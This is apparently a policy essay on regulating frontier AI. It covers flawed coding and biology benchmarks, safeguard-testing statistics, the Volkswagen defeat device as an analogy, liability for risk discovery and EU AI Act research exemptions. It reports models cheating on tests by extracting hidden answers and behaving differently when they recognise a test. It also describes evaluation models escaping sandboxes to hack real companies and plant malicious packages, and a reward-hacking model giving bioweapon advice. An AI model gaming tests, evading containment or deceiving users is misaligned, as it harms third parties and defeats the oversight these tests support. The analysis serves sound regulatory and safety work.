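SWE-bench Pro was until recently a leading test of how well models write software. Each task requires a change to a real software project, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI uses such results in its safety decisions, and in July 2026 it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents with access to the code then examined each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. The first method found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent).

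Some of the broken tasks make models look worse, because the hidden tests reject correct solutions or the instructions leave out a requirement. Others make models look better, because the tests accept incomplete work. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Even if the top model solved every sound task, at least 7.7 percentage points of its score came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken, based on the lower count of those tasks. More tasks may be broken, since neither review covered the 445 that the filter had let through.

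In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It was abandoning an earlier version of the benchmark because of contamination (test material had entered models' training data). By July, OpenAI had retracted the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A regulation that adopted SWE-bench Pro in March would have relied on a discredited test by August.

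A model's skill at writing software is also only loosely related to how dangerous it is. Tests of biological knowledge are more closely related to harm, but Anterola and colleagues found that they barely measure the practical skill needed to make a weapon.

### One model, several scores

Even a sound set of tasks can produce very different results depending on how testers score them. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended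 on how the testers treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

If a law required extra safeguards at 48 hours, the model would be below the threshold on the first method and above it on the other two. Each method has some merit, because a model that steals the answer has not done the task but has shown a skill that matters a great deal to anyone worried about hacking.

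METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but a carmaker could have challenged a safety standard that depended on this kind of judgement.

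Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember between steps. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports results from September 2026 for the model on two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent on a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

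Scores also depended on how much reasoning testers allowed. At the "low" setting, the score fell to 17.5 per cent on the standard harness, while on the second harness it never fell below 96.7 per cent. Astra therefore scored anywhere from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent on the official harness, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI replied with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). News sites then compared that 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this mistake.

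ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model learns, which is not itself a danger, but scores on a test of hacking skill would depend on the harness in the same way. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies fairly and the other to find out what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A regulator worried about misuse should want the highest score anyone can get, because attackers will use whatever set-up works best. A developer trying to stay below a threshold would want a lower score. A law would have to specify the harness or require the highest score from several, and somebody would have to update the list of harnesses every few months.

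### Biological tests that nobody can compare

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* on 19 October 2026. The paper found that developers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

The baseline is what people could do without the model, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose novices get 40 per cent of the steps in a laboratory procedure right with a new model's help. If they would get 10 per cent right unaided, 30 per cent with a search engine and 38 per cent with last year's model, the new model adds 30, 10 or 2 percentage points. Three developers whose models performed equally well could each honestly report a different one of these figures, and a regulator with a threshold of 5 points would find that two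 models exceeded it and one did not.

Developers also leave out details that an outsider would need to check their results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with three models in spring 2025. These were among the most detailed available, but each included useful information that the others lacked. Safeguards are also hard to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) found no agreed way to judge whether they work.

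Much of this can be fixed, because it is more a problem of record-keeping than of science. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should report about such tests. A working group at NTI (2026), a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, is drafting voluntary conventions, but it will not certify results. Careful documentation can help different testers get the same result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS, a research non-profit, reports that it reproduced OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4 on this coding benchmark, and documents the set-up it used. But documentation cannot make a flawed test meaningful, and about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

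### How many clean trials it takes

Developers design safeguards to fail rarely, and rare failures are hard to measure. Suppose testers send a model n dangerous requests and it refuses all of them. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a result this clean would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

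(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trials. If the model fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

The last column of the table shows how many failures the upper bound would still allow in a service that handled ten million requests of this kind a day.

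| Clean trials | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

In practice most requests are harmless. If only 1 in 1,000 of the ten million were dangerous, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on those would mean about one failure a day. That would not matter if the failure were a rude answer, but it would be intolerable if it were a usable plan for a biological weapon.

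A developer can send 30,000 automated requests cheaply, but a person or another AI system has to grade the answers. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 1,000 would report about 30 failures even if the model had made none. If the grader missed half of the real failures, the true upper bound on the failure rate would be twice the reported one. To prove that a model rarely fails, testers therefore also have to prove that their grader rarely makes mistakes.

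The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers produce 30,000 requests by writing 300 and rewording each one 100 times, and the model responds the same way to every version of a request, they have effectively run only 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 100.

People trying to break the safeguards violate the assumption more seriously, because they search for wording that works, then reuse and share it, rather than sending a random sample of requests. Even automated guessing would probably find such wording within 10,000 attempts against a model that fails once in 10,000. After that, the relevant failure rate is that wording's success rate, which could be close to 100 per cent until the developer blocks it.

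An average failure rate is still useful for accidents, such as a chatbot's errors about medicines, because ordinary users are not trying to cause them. For deliberate misuse, it would make more sense to measure the time and skill needed to break the safeguards. A law could require, for example, that a team of paid experts with full knowledge of the defences fail to find a widely reusable jailbreak within 500 hours. Results would vary between teams, making this standard less consistent, but it would reflect how attacks actually happen.

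Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology warns. Testers may be examining the wrong version of a model. GovAI points out that biological evaluations have mostly covered the standard public release, and have less consistently covered trusted access programmes, which give selected users access on different terms. A clean result for the public version would not support any conclusion about a version with weaker refusals.

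### Rules that miss their purpose

Lawmakers usually have to regulate a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they care about. LawAI's article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses its title phrase for legal rules that rely on a proxy unsuccessfully. Proxies are often useful. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. But a rule based on a proxy can become underinclusive, missing conduct it was supposed to cover, or overinclusive, catching harmless conduct.

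As technology changes, a legal threshold can start to cover ordinary products and miss the capabilities it was meant to control. From 1991 the US restricted exports of computers that exceeded 195 million theoretical operations per second, to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85,000 million. By then anyone could link cheap machines into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers, yet the government kept using theoretical operations per second as its measure until 2006. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* expects compute thresholds for AI to become outdated in the same way as training becomes cheaper and more efficient.

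Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a proxy can fail when the regulated company works against it. American law limited the nitrogen oxides a car could emit, and regulators certified cars with a standard laboratory test. The company installed software that detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

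The agency did not discover Volkswagen's deception with its own tests, which critics had called predictable and outdated, as Krisher and Daly (2015) reported for the Associated Press. Researchers at West Virginia University found unexplained emissions while working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

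One could call the case simple fraud, since American law already banned such software, but Europe's experience suggests that the proxy was also poor. The EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) writes that European diesel cars in general emitted far more nitrogen oxides in normal driving than the limits allowed, and blames both the test procedure and weak enforcement. People in the field knew about the gap before the scandal. The ICCT, the organisation behind the West Virginia study, had already analysed on-road measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips (ICCT 2014), and most of the European data came from members of the working group revising the EU's test.

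A developer could build something like a defeat device into an AI model, such as a filter that recognises the regulator's questions and refuses only those. It could also get a good score less deliberately, by training the model on material that contains the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that a model may take shortcuts even when the task forbids them. A law with a performance threshold should therefore include an equivalent of the ban on defeat devices, making it an offence to train a model on the official test questions or to make it handle test requests differently. This would not stop every developer, but a rule that depends on a score needs some penalty for faking it.

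### What carries over from other industries

Supporters of thresholds can fairly reply that other industries also have imperfect tests, and that regulators use them anyway, along with safety margins, unannounced tests and checks on products already in use. For example, regulators kept testing cars after Volkswagen was caught cheating on emissions tests. Some of these remedies would work better for AI than others.

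Europe's new diesel rules show how a legal limit can include a margin for a less accurate test. The EU added a road test that uses portable instruments, which are less accurate than laboratory ones. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides was 80 milligrams per kilometre. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) at first let cars emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams, to give manufacturers time to adapt. Later the margin was to cover only the uncertainty of the instruments. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*, the margin had fallen to 43 per cent above the laboratory limit, or about 114 milligrams, when a review of more than 550 tests concluded that 23 per cent would be enough. According to DieselNet's *EU*, the road test forced carmakers to fit more robust emissions controls.

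Engineers could calculate that margin because they could compare the portable instruments with better ones. AI testers can measure how much a score varies between runs, and a regulator could set its threshold low enough to allow for that. But a margin does not work for disagreement about what to count, because nobody has a better instrument that measures a model's true ability. The highest of the three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 20 times the lowest, and a margin that wide would put a great many ordinary models over the threshold.

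Secret tests carry over better to AI. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions "reasonably expected to be encountered in normal operation and use". According to Good Morning America, EPA official Christopher Grundler said, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are."

AI test questions need to be kept unpublished, because a score on published questions is a poor guide to performance on new ones. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), one entrant in a contest on ARC-AGI-3 found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the score on the hidden set. The EU has begun to commission its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats. The Commission has also drafted procedures for evaluating general-purpose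 models itself, and the Future of Life Institute welcomed them in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can read every question the regulator sends, so the regulator would need access that leaves no records or would have to use each question only once. Secrecy also conflicts with the requirement in *Chrysler* that others be able to repeat the test. The EPA solved this by keeping its standard test for certification and using unannounced tests to look for cheating. An AI regulator could do the same and treat a large gap between a model's scores on published and secret tests as grounds for an investigation.

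The checks used after cars go on sale would work only partly for general-purpose AI. A developer that hosts its own model can change or withdraw it within hours, much faster than a carmaker can recall half a million cars, although nobody can recall a model whose files the public has downloaded. Detecting a problem is harder. University researchers could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust on the road, but only the developer can see most conversations with a chatbot. GovAI found little visibility into how developers monitor and respond to biological risks after release. Issues in Science and Technology cites a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that monitoring after release generally lags behind testing before it. Better monitoring would correct the original test's mistakes about frequent, minor harms, but it is much less useful for a harm that must not happen even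 once.

Lawmakers can also plan for a test to go out of date. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends writing a rule's purpose into its text, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and letting agencies change the proxy quickly. The Commerce Department showed that quick changes are possible in October 2023, when it put a revised rule into force less than a week after announcing it, in response to Nvidia redesigning its chips to stay just within American export limits. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* suggests giving every major evaluation framework an expiry date, which would be sensible for benchmarks that lose their value in a few months.

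With these precautions, a regulator could reasonably use today's tests to decide which models need a closer look or an inexpensive safeguard, since a wrong result would do the developer little harm. Blocking a release because of one score would be much harder to justify, since a change of harness or scoring rule could reverse the result. Certifying a model as safe would be harder still, because a model's failure at a task shows only that the testers could not get it to succeed with the methods they tried. Success is stronger evidence. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network has shown that it can do so, provided the testers have checked that it did not exploit a fault in the test. A threshold should therefore add duties for a model that crosses it without excusing a model that stays below it.

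## Whether a duty to identify risks makes developers look harder for them

A duty to identify risks could discourage AI developers from looking for them if the law holds developers responsible for the risks they find. When a company finds a danger, it usually creates a record, and if someone is later hurt, their lawyers can use the record to prove that the company knew. The company might therefore decide that it is safer not to look.

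Lawyers do give companies this kind of advice. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a guide from the legal website FindLaw about an engineer who emails his supervisor about a possible design fault, thinking he is helping, when the email may later be used against the company in court. The paper also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a case about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, the trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award. California's complaint against OpenAI likewise cites more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI itself reported.

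Ford went wrong by selling the Pinto without fixing its fuel tank, not by testing it. A developer that finds and fixes a danger has a record that helps its defence. Ignorance is also a poor defence where courts apply constructive knowledge, which treats a company as knowing what it should have known, as the court did with asbestos makers in *Borel*.

The software that runs a test of an AI model usually saves a transcript of what the model did, so evidence of a risk often exists whether or not the developer looks for it. When Anthropic searched its old transcripts in July 2026, it found that its models had broken into real companies' computers as early as April. If it had not looked, the transcripts would still have been on its servers for somebody else to find. A company could delete its transcripts, but it would lose useful research data, and courts can punish a company for destroying evidence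 once it expects a lawsuit.

### What it costs not to look

Whether a developer saves money by not looking for risks depends on what the law counts as knowledge. Suppose a test for a particular danger costs $1 million. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model has the danger, and fixing it would cost $20 million. If the model has the danger and the developer releases it without the fix, there is a 20 per cent chance of an accident that does $300 million of harm. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the test never misses the danger and that the fix removes it completely.

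A developer that finds the danger faces an expected liability of $60 million (20 per cent of $300 million) if it does nothing, so it will pay $20 million for the fix. In millions of dollars, the average cost of testing is therefore

1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3

If the developer does not test, the average harm is

0.1 × 0.2 × 300 = 6

If testing costs a developer $3 million and prevents $6 million of harm, it is worthwhile for society. But if the developer is liable only for dangers it actually knew about, it pays nothing for not testing, and the victims bear the whole $6 million. If it is also liable for dangers it should have known about, it pays $6 million for not testing, so it will test.

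The backfire argument is therefore a good objection to a law that penalizes developers for risks they know about without requiring them to look for any. It is a reason to worry about the Senate proposal if, as Reuters first reported, the proposal covers only known risks. The argument is much weaker against a duty to identify foreseeable risks, because developers can then be penalized for risks they failed to identify.

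However, a court may not detect that a developer neglected to test. Victims may not know that an AI model was involved, or may be unable to prove that a reasonable test would have found the problem.

| Chance that the court recognises the neglect | Average cost of not testing | Cheaper choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | $6 million | Test |
| 75 per cent | $4.5 million | Test |
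| 50 per cent | $3 million | No difference |
| 25 per cent | $1.5 million | Do not test |
| 0 per cent | Nothing | Do not test |

With these numbers, constructive knowledge makes testing financially worthwhile only if courts catch at least half of the developers that neglect to test. Even if courts caught all of them, testing might not be worthwhile if an accident's damages exceeded what the developer could pay. A developer with only $100 million to pay its victims would lose $2 million on average by not testing, which is less than testing would cost.

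A regulatory duty can help because regulators can enforce it even if no accident occurs. Suppose courts recognise neglect a quarter of the time, so that not testing costs a developer an expected $1.5 million. If a regulator also inspects one developer in ten each year and fines those that have not tested, any fine above $15 million would make testing cheaper.

The developer might still test badly on purpose. A superficial test that cost $200,000 and found only a tenth of the real dangers would cost $400,000 on average, including the occasional fix. The proper test would be cheaper only if a court or regulator recognized the superficial one as inadequate at least about half the time. The developer might also run a proper test and then hide the result. It would fix the danger only if it thought the record had more than a one in three chance of coming out after an accident, because $20 million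 is a third of $60 million. A duty to identify risks therefore needs someone outside the company who can judge how well the company searched and what it did with the results.

### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

The best evidence on how companies respond to such duties comes from pollution control. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used several years of data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those subject to these rules with the rest. Those subject to the rules cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less toxic waste.

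*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* reached a similar conclusion using differences in when states adopted their programmes and what the programmes contained. It also found that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 had a significant effect on toxic releases. These results would be unexpected if planning duties generally made companies avoid examining their own hazards.

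Both studies used a national register to which factories must report their own releases, so a factory could appear cleaner by reporting less. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that better monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators can check the figures. Voluntary reports are less reliable than compulsory ones. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied a voluntary programme for reducing pollution but used the compulsory register, because earlier research had found that companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts were strategically biased.

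The evidence supports the claim that a duty to plan can lead AI companies to deal with hazards they might otherwise ignore. It is weaker evidence that a duty would make them discover unfamiliar hazards. A factory manager knows which chemicals to look for and can measure what goes into a process and what comes out. Using less of a chemical may also save money, whereas a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model usually has to spend money or give up sales. A fall in routine pollution is much easier to measure than a fall in the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

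### Leniency for companies that report themselves

Environmental regulators have also tried to reduce the legal risk companies face when they look for violations and find them. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the fine for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it promptly and correct it. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. Some states went further and let companies keep their audit reports out of court.

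A promise of lower fines would help most when the harm has already happened. In the example above, the developer gains from finding a danger because it can fix the problem before anyone is hurt. A company that searches its old records for past accidents can only discover that it owes somebody money, so it has more reason not to look.

It is hard to measure how well such promises work because nobody can count the audits that companies decided not to carry out. A privilege that keeps audit reports out of court may encourage companies to look for problems, but it deprives victims of the best evidence of what the company knew. Reducing the fine is better because the company still has to reveal the violation.

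The EPA's policy gives no leniency for violations that companies find through monitoring the law already requires. An AI law that copied this condition would exclude most of what a duty to identify risks would turn up. The law would instead have to offer leniency for what developers find in a compulsory search, while keeping the full penalty for those that search badly or hide what they find.

### Anthropic's search through its own records

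Anthropic's behaviour in July 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of the backfire argument. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar in cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can hack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure, not any legal duty, as the reason for the search.

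Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations. The models were supposed to break into fictional companies inside a closed test environment, and Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. A misconfiguration at the firm running the tests had left the connection open.

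In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

Anthropic searched for past harm, where finding something brings the least benefit and the most liability. It notified the victims on 27 July and the public three days later. It could probably have kept quiet, at least for a while, because neither of the two victims it had reached by the time it published its account had noticed anything.

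One company's conduct is not strong evidence about the rest, particularly when the company promotes itself as unusually careful. The public also never hears about developers that searched and hid the results. OpenAI's disclosure had just made journalists and regulators more likely to ask every large developer the same question, so even a company that cared only about money might have decided to look before anyone asked.

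The timing also supports a duty. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real systems since April, but Anthropic only began searching for such cases in response to another company's scandal. It acknowledged that checking the internet connection before the tests and monitoring them live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A duty to identify the risks of testing might have prompted Anthropic to do both.

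However, more searching would not have solved everything, because a legal duty can make a developer run more tests but does not ensure that it thinks of the right ones. In a later assessment of its models' behavior, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe (misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intentions). It has since added a test that gives a model a task with no permitted solution, to see whether the model breaks the rules to complete it.

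### Evidence that companies have no reason to publish

Casper and his co-authors argue, contrary to the backfire argument, that without a duty to identify risks, the evidence needed for good rules may never appear. Developers hold much of that evidence, and they have little reason to publish anything that could justify regulating them. Yet politicians and researchers often say that AI laws should wait for better evidence of harm. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, for example, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

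They give the example of Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023 and that sometimes deceived or threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions that had led to them. Other developers could have learned from such a report, but publishing it was not in Microsoft's interest.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on releasing a certain kind of model is an example of the first, and a requirement to assess a model's risks and write down the results is an example of the second. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce a reporting requirement sooner, because the requirement would produce the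 missing evidence.

They list 15 such measures, including internal and external risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers. Nine require developers to document something. Two more are meant to stop the documents from becoming empty formalities, by giving regulators access to them (and the public access to redacted versions) and by letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined, including the EU, the UK and the US, let courts make that comparison. California's SB 1047 would have allowed it.

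They expect these rules to reverse the incentive behind the FindLaw advice. If the law requires a record, a company can no longer protect itself by writing nothing down, and a poor record will look bad beside a competitor's good one. This is a persuasive answer to the backfire argument, but it depends on outside scrutiny, because a company that expects nobody knowledgeable to read its record can let its lawyers write it.

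The paper is less convincing about the fear that disclosure will lead to stricter laws. It argues that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how policy ought to work. That gives the public a good reason to want the evidence, but for the same reason a company might not want to collect it. Voluntary disclosure is therefore unlikely to be enough.

### Whether compliance takes people away from research

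Another objection is that compliance would take up safety researchers' time. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and writing documents for a regulator leaves them less time to develop better tests.

There is little public data on what such duties cost frontier developers, and the closest evidence concerns delays. According to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, GovAI studied 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld at least 11 per cent of their releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, compared with the US. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases.

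But the main obstacle was data protection law, not any duty to identify the risks of AI. The AI Act was too recent to have had much effect on these figures. The figures also measure how long customers waited, so they don't show how many safety researchers were doing paperwork.

A large developer could probably afford to replace the research time lost to a new law. As a rough calculation, suppose a company has 200 safety researchers and the law takes up a tenth of their time, equivalent to the work of 20 people. Hiring 20 more at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is 2 per cent of revenue for a company just large enough to fall under SB 53's most demanding duties. Finding 20 people with the right skills might take much longer than finding the money, so the objection is strongest in the first year or two after a law passes.

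A company can also move people from other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security effort that began in April, before the incidents in July came to light. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left the teams that train new models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. No law required this effort, and although security work took priority over research where necessary, much of the work that gave way was on products and new models.

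How much a duty would take from research also depends on what it requires. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon is safety research whether or not a law requires it, and Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to risk assessments. A duty takes time from research when it adds work that nobody would otherwise do, such as writing up the same test in three formats for three governments. Lawmakers could avoid most of that by agreeing on one format. The objection is stronger for smaller companies, which have fewer staff to reassign and may not already be doing the assessments.

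### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Developers often deliberately test a model before release without the safeguards that its users will have. If the model refuses to hack, testers learn how well the refusals work but not what an attacker could do after getting around them. The models in Anthropic's July incidents had been through safety training, but they ran without the classifiers (automated filters) that block prohibited hacking in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic says those classifiers would have prevented the incidents.

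Some research requires deliberately making a model dangerous. In an experiment that Anthropic described in August, researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating, to see whether this would make it behave badly elsewhere, and it did. Another AI model simulated the results of every action the model took, so none of them reached a real computer. In these simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader.

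A law that held this experiment to the safety standard for released products would prohibit it, even though the experiment taught researchers something useful about how dangerous behaviour arises. But exempting all research would be just as bad, because research models can hurt people outside the laboratory. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by the European think tank CFG, adds that someone could steal a model that researchers had made dangerous on purpose, or the developer could release it by accident. CFG wants companies to provide safety guarantees before they train such models.

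That would be difficult for the experiment on cheating, since nobody knew beforehand how the model would turn out. A more practical duty would let researchers build a dangerous model as long as it could not reach outside systems, someone was watching it, and they had a means of stopping it. The simulated experiment would have met that requirement, but Anthropic's hacking tests would not have.

Anthropic's response to the July incidents shows what such a duty might contain. On 23 July it stopped all its cyber evaluations. It resumed its internal ones once it had added protections, including a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the test and alerts a person. By 31 August it had also resumed external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, after asking outside testers to commit to new practices:

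- run tests without internet access by default, and check the connection before each evaluation;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin;
- confirm that the task is possible, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for ways around the rules;
- tell the model which systems it may attack;
- monitor every run live and stop any that goes beyond its limits.

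These measures are a small burden compared with a halt. During the halt, outside experts could not look for dangerous hacking abilities in Anthropic's unreleased models, so stopping the tests itself had a safety drawback. The company also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

A law that required a halt after every discovery would again give developers a reason not to look for risks. In the earlier example, testing costs less than not testing as long as a discovery costs the developer less than $50 million in total. The fix alone costs $20 million, so a compulsory halt costing more than $30 million would make not testing cheaper, even if courts caught every case of neglect. A better law would require a halt only when containment had failed, and would stop only similar tests until the developer had fixed the fault.

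### What the AI Act exempts

Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this limit seems to be written for planned trials, and it is doubtful whether it would apply to a laboratory test that reached the internet by accident.

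Some duties still apply before release despite the exemptions. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The difficult case is a model that the developer never releases. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

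In its report on the July attack, OpenAI said that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026) notes this in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that such models may still fall under the Act. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, considers the treatment of unreleased models a structural gap in the law. On 29 August the Commission confirmed that it had sent its first formal requests for information under its new powers. According to the commentary, these went to more than 30 developers and concerned systemic risk.

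*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the most detailed argument that the Act can cover unreleased models. A developer that uses a model for its own work normally builds it into a larger system, with software that lets it run programs or read files. Using that system in the EU, even for the company's own purposes, may count as putting it into service. If it does, Recital 97 treats the model inside as placed on the market, so the duties for general-purpose models would apply.

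The same recital limits this argument. It exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the training software for the company's next commercial model might well count as essential. According to Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines list some internal use as an example of placing a model on the market.

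A model that a company had only tested, and never used for anything else, would probably be exempt from the Act under Article 2(8), so whether the Act covered OpenAI's research model may depend on what else the company used it for. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the July attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office about the attack.

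American state law is clearer. SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. Huxiu notes that Illinois' law also lists development among the activities it covers, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin when a company deploys a model.

The Act exempts scientific research but does not define the term. Pistillo suggests borrowing from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product research under REACH includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study it would usually be scientific research, while making the next commercial model faster would be product research.

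Size is a poor test of whether a project is scientific, as Pistillo acknowledges, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous. Purpose is not much better, because a discovery about how models learn can end up in a product a few months later. The requirement of controlled conditions is the most useful part of the comparison. A badly contained model is dangerous whatever the researchers hoped to learn from it, so lawmakers should make the exemption depend on containment.

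### Protecting outside researchers

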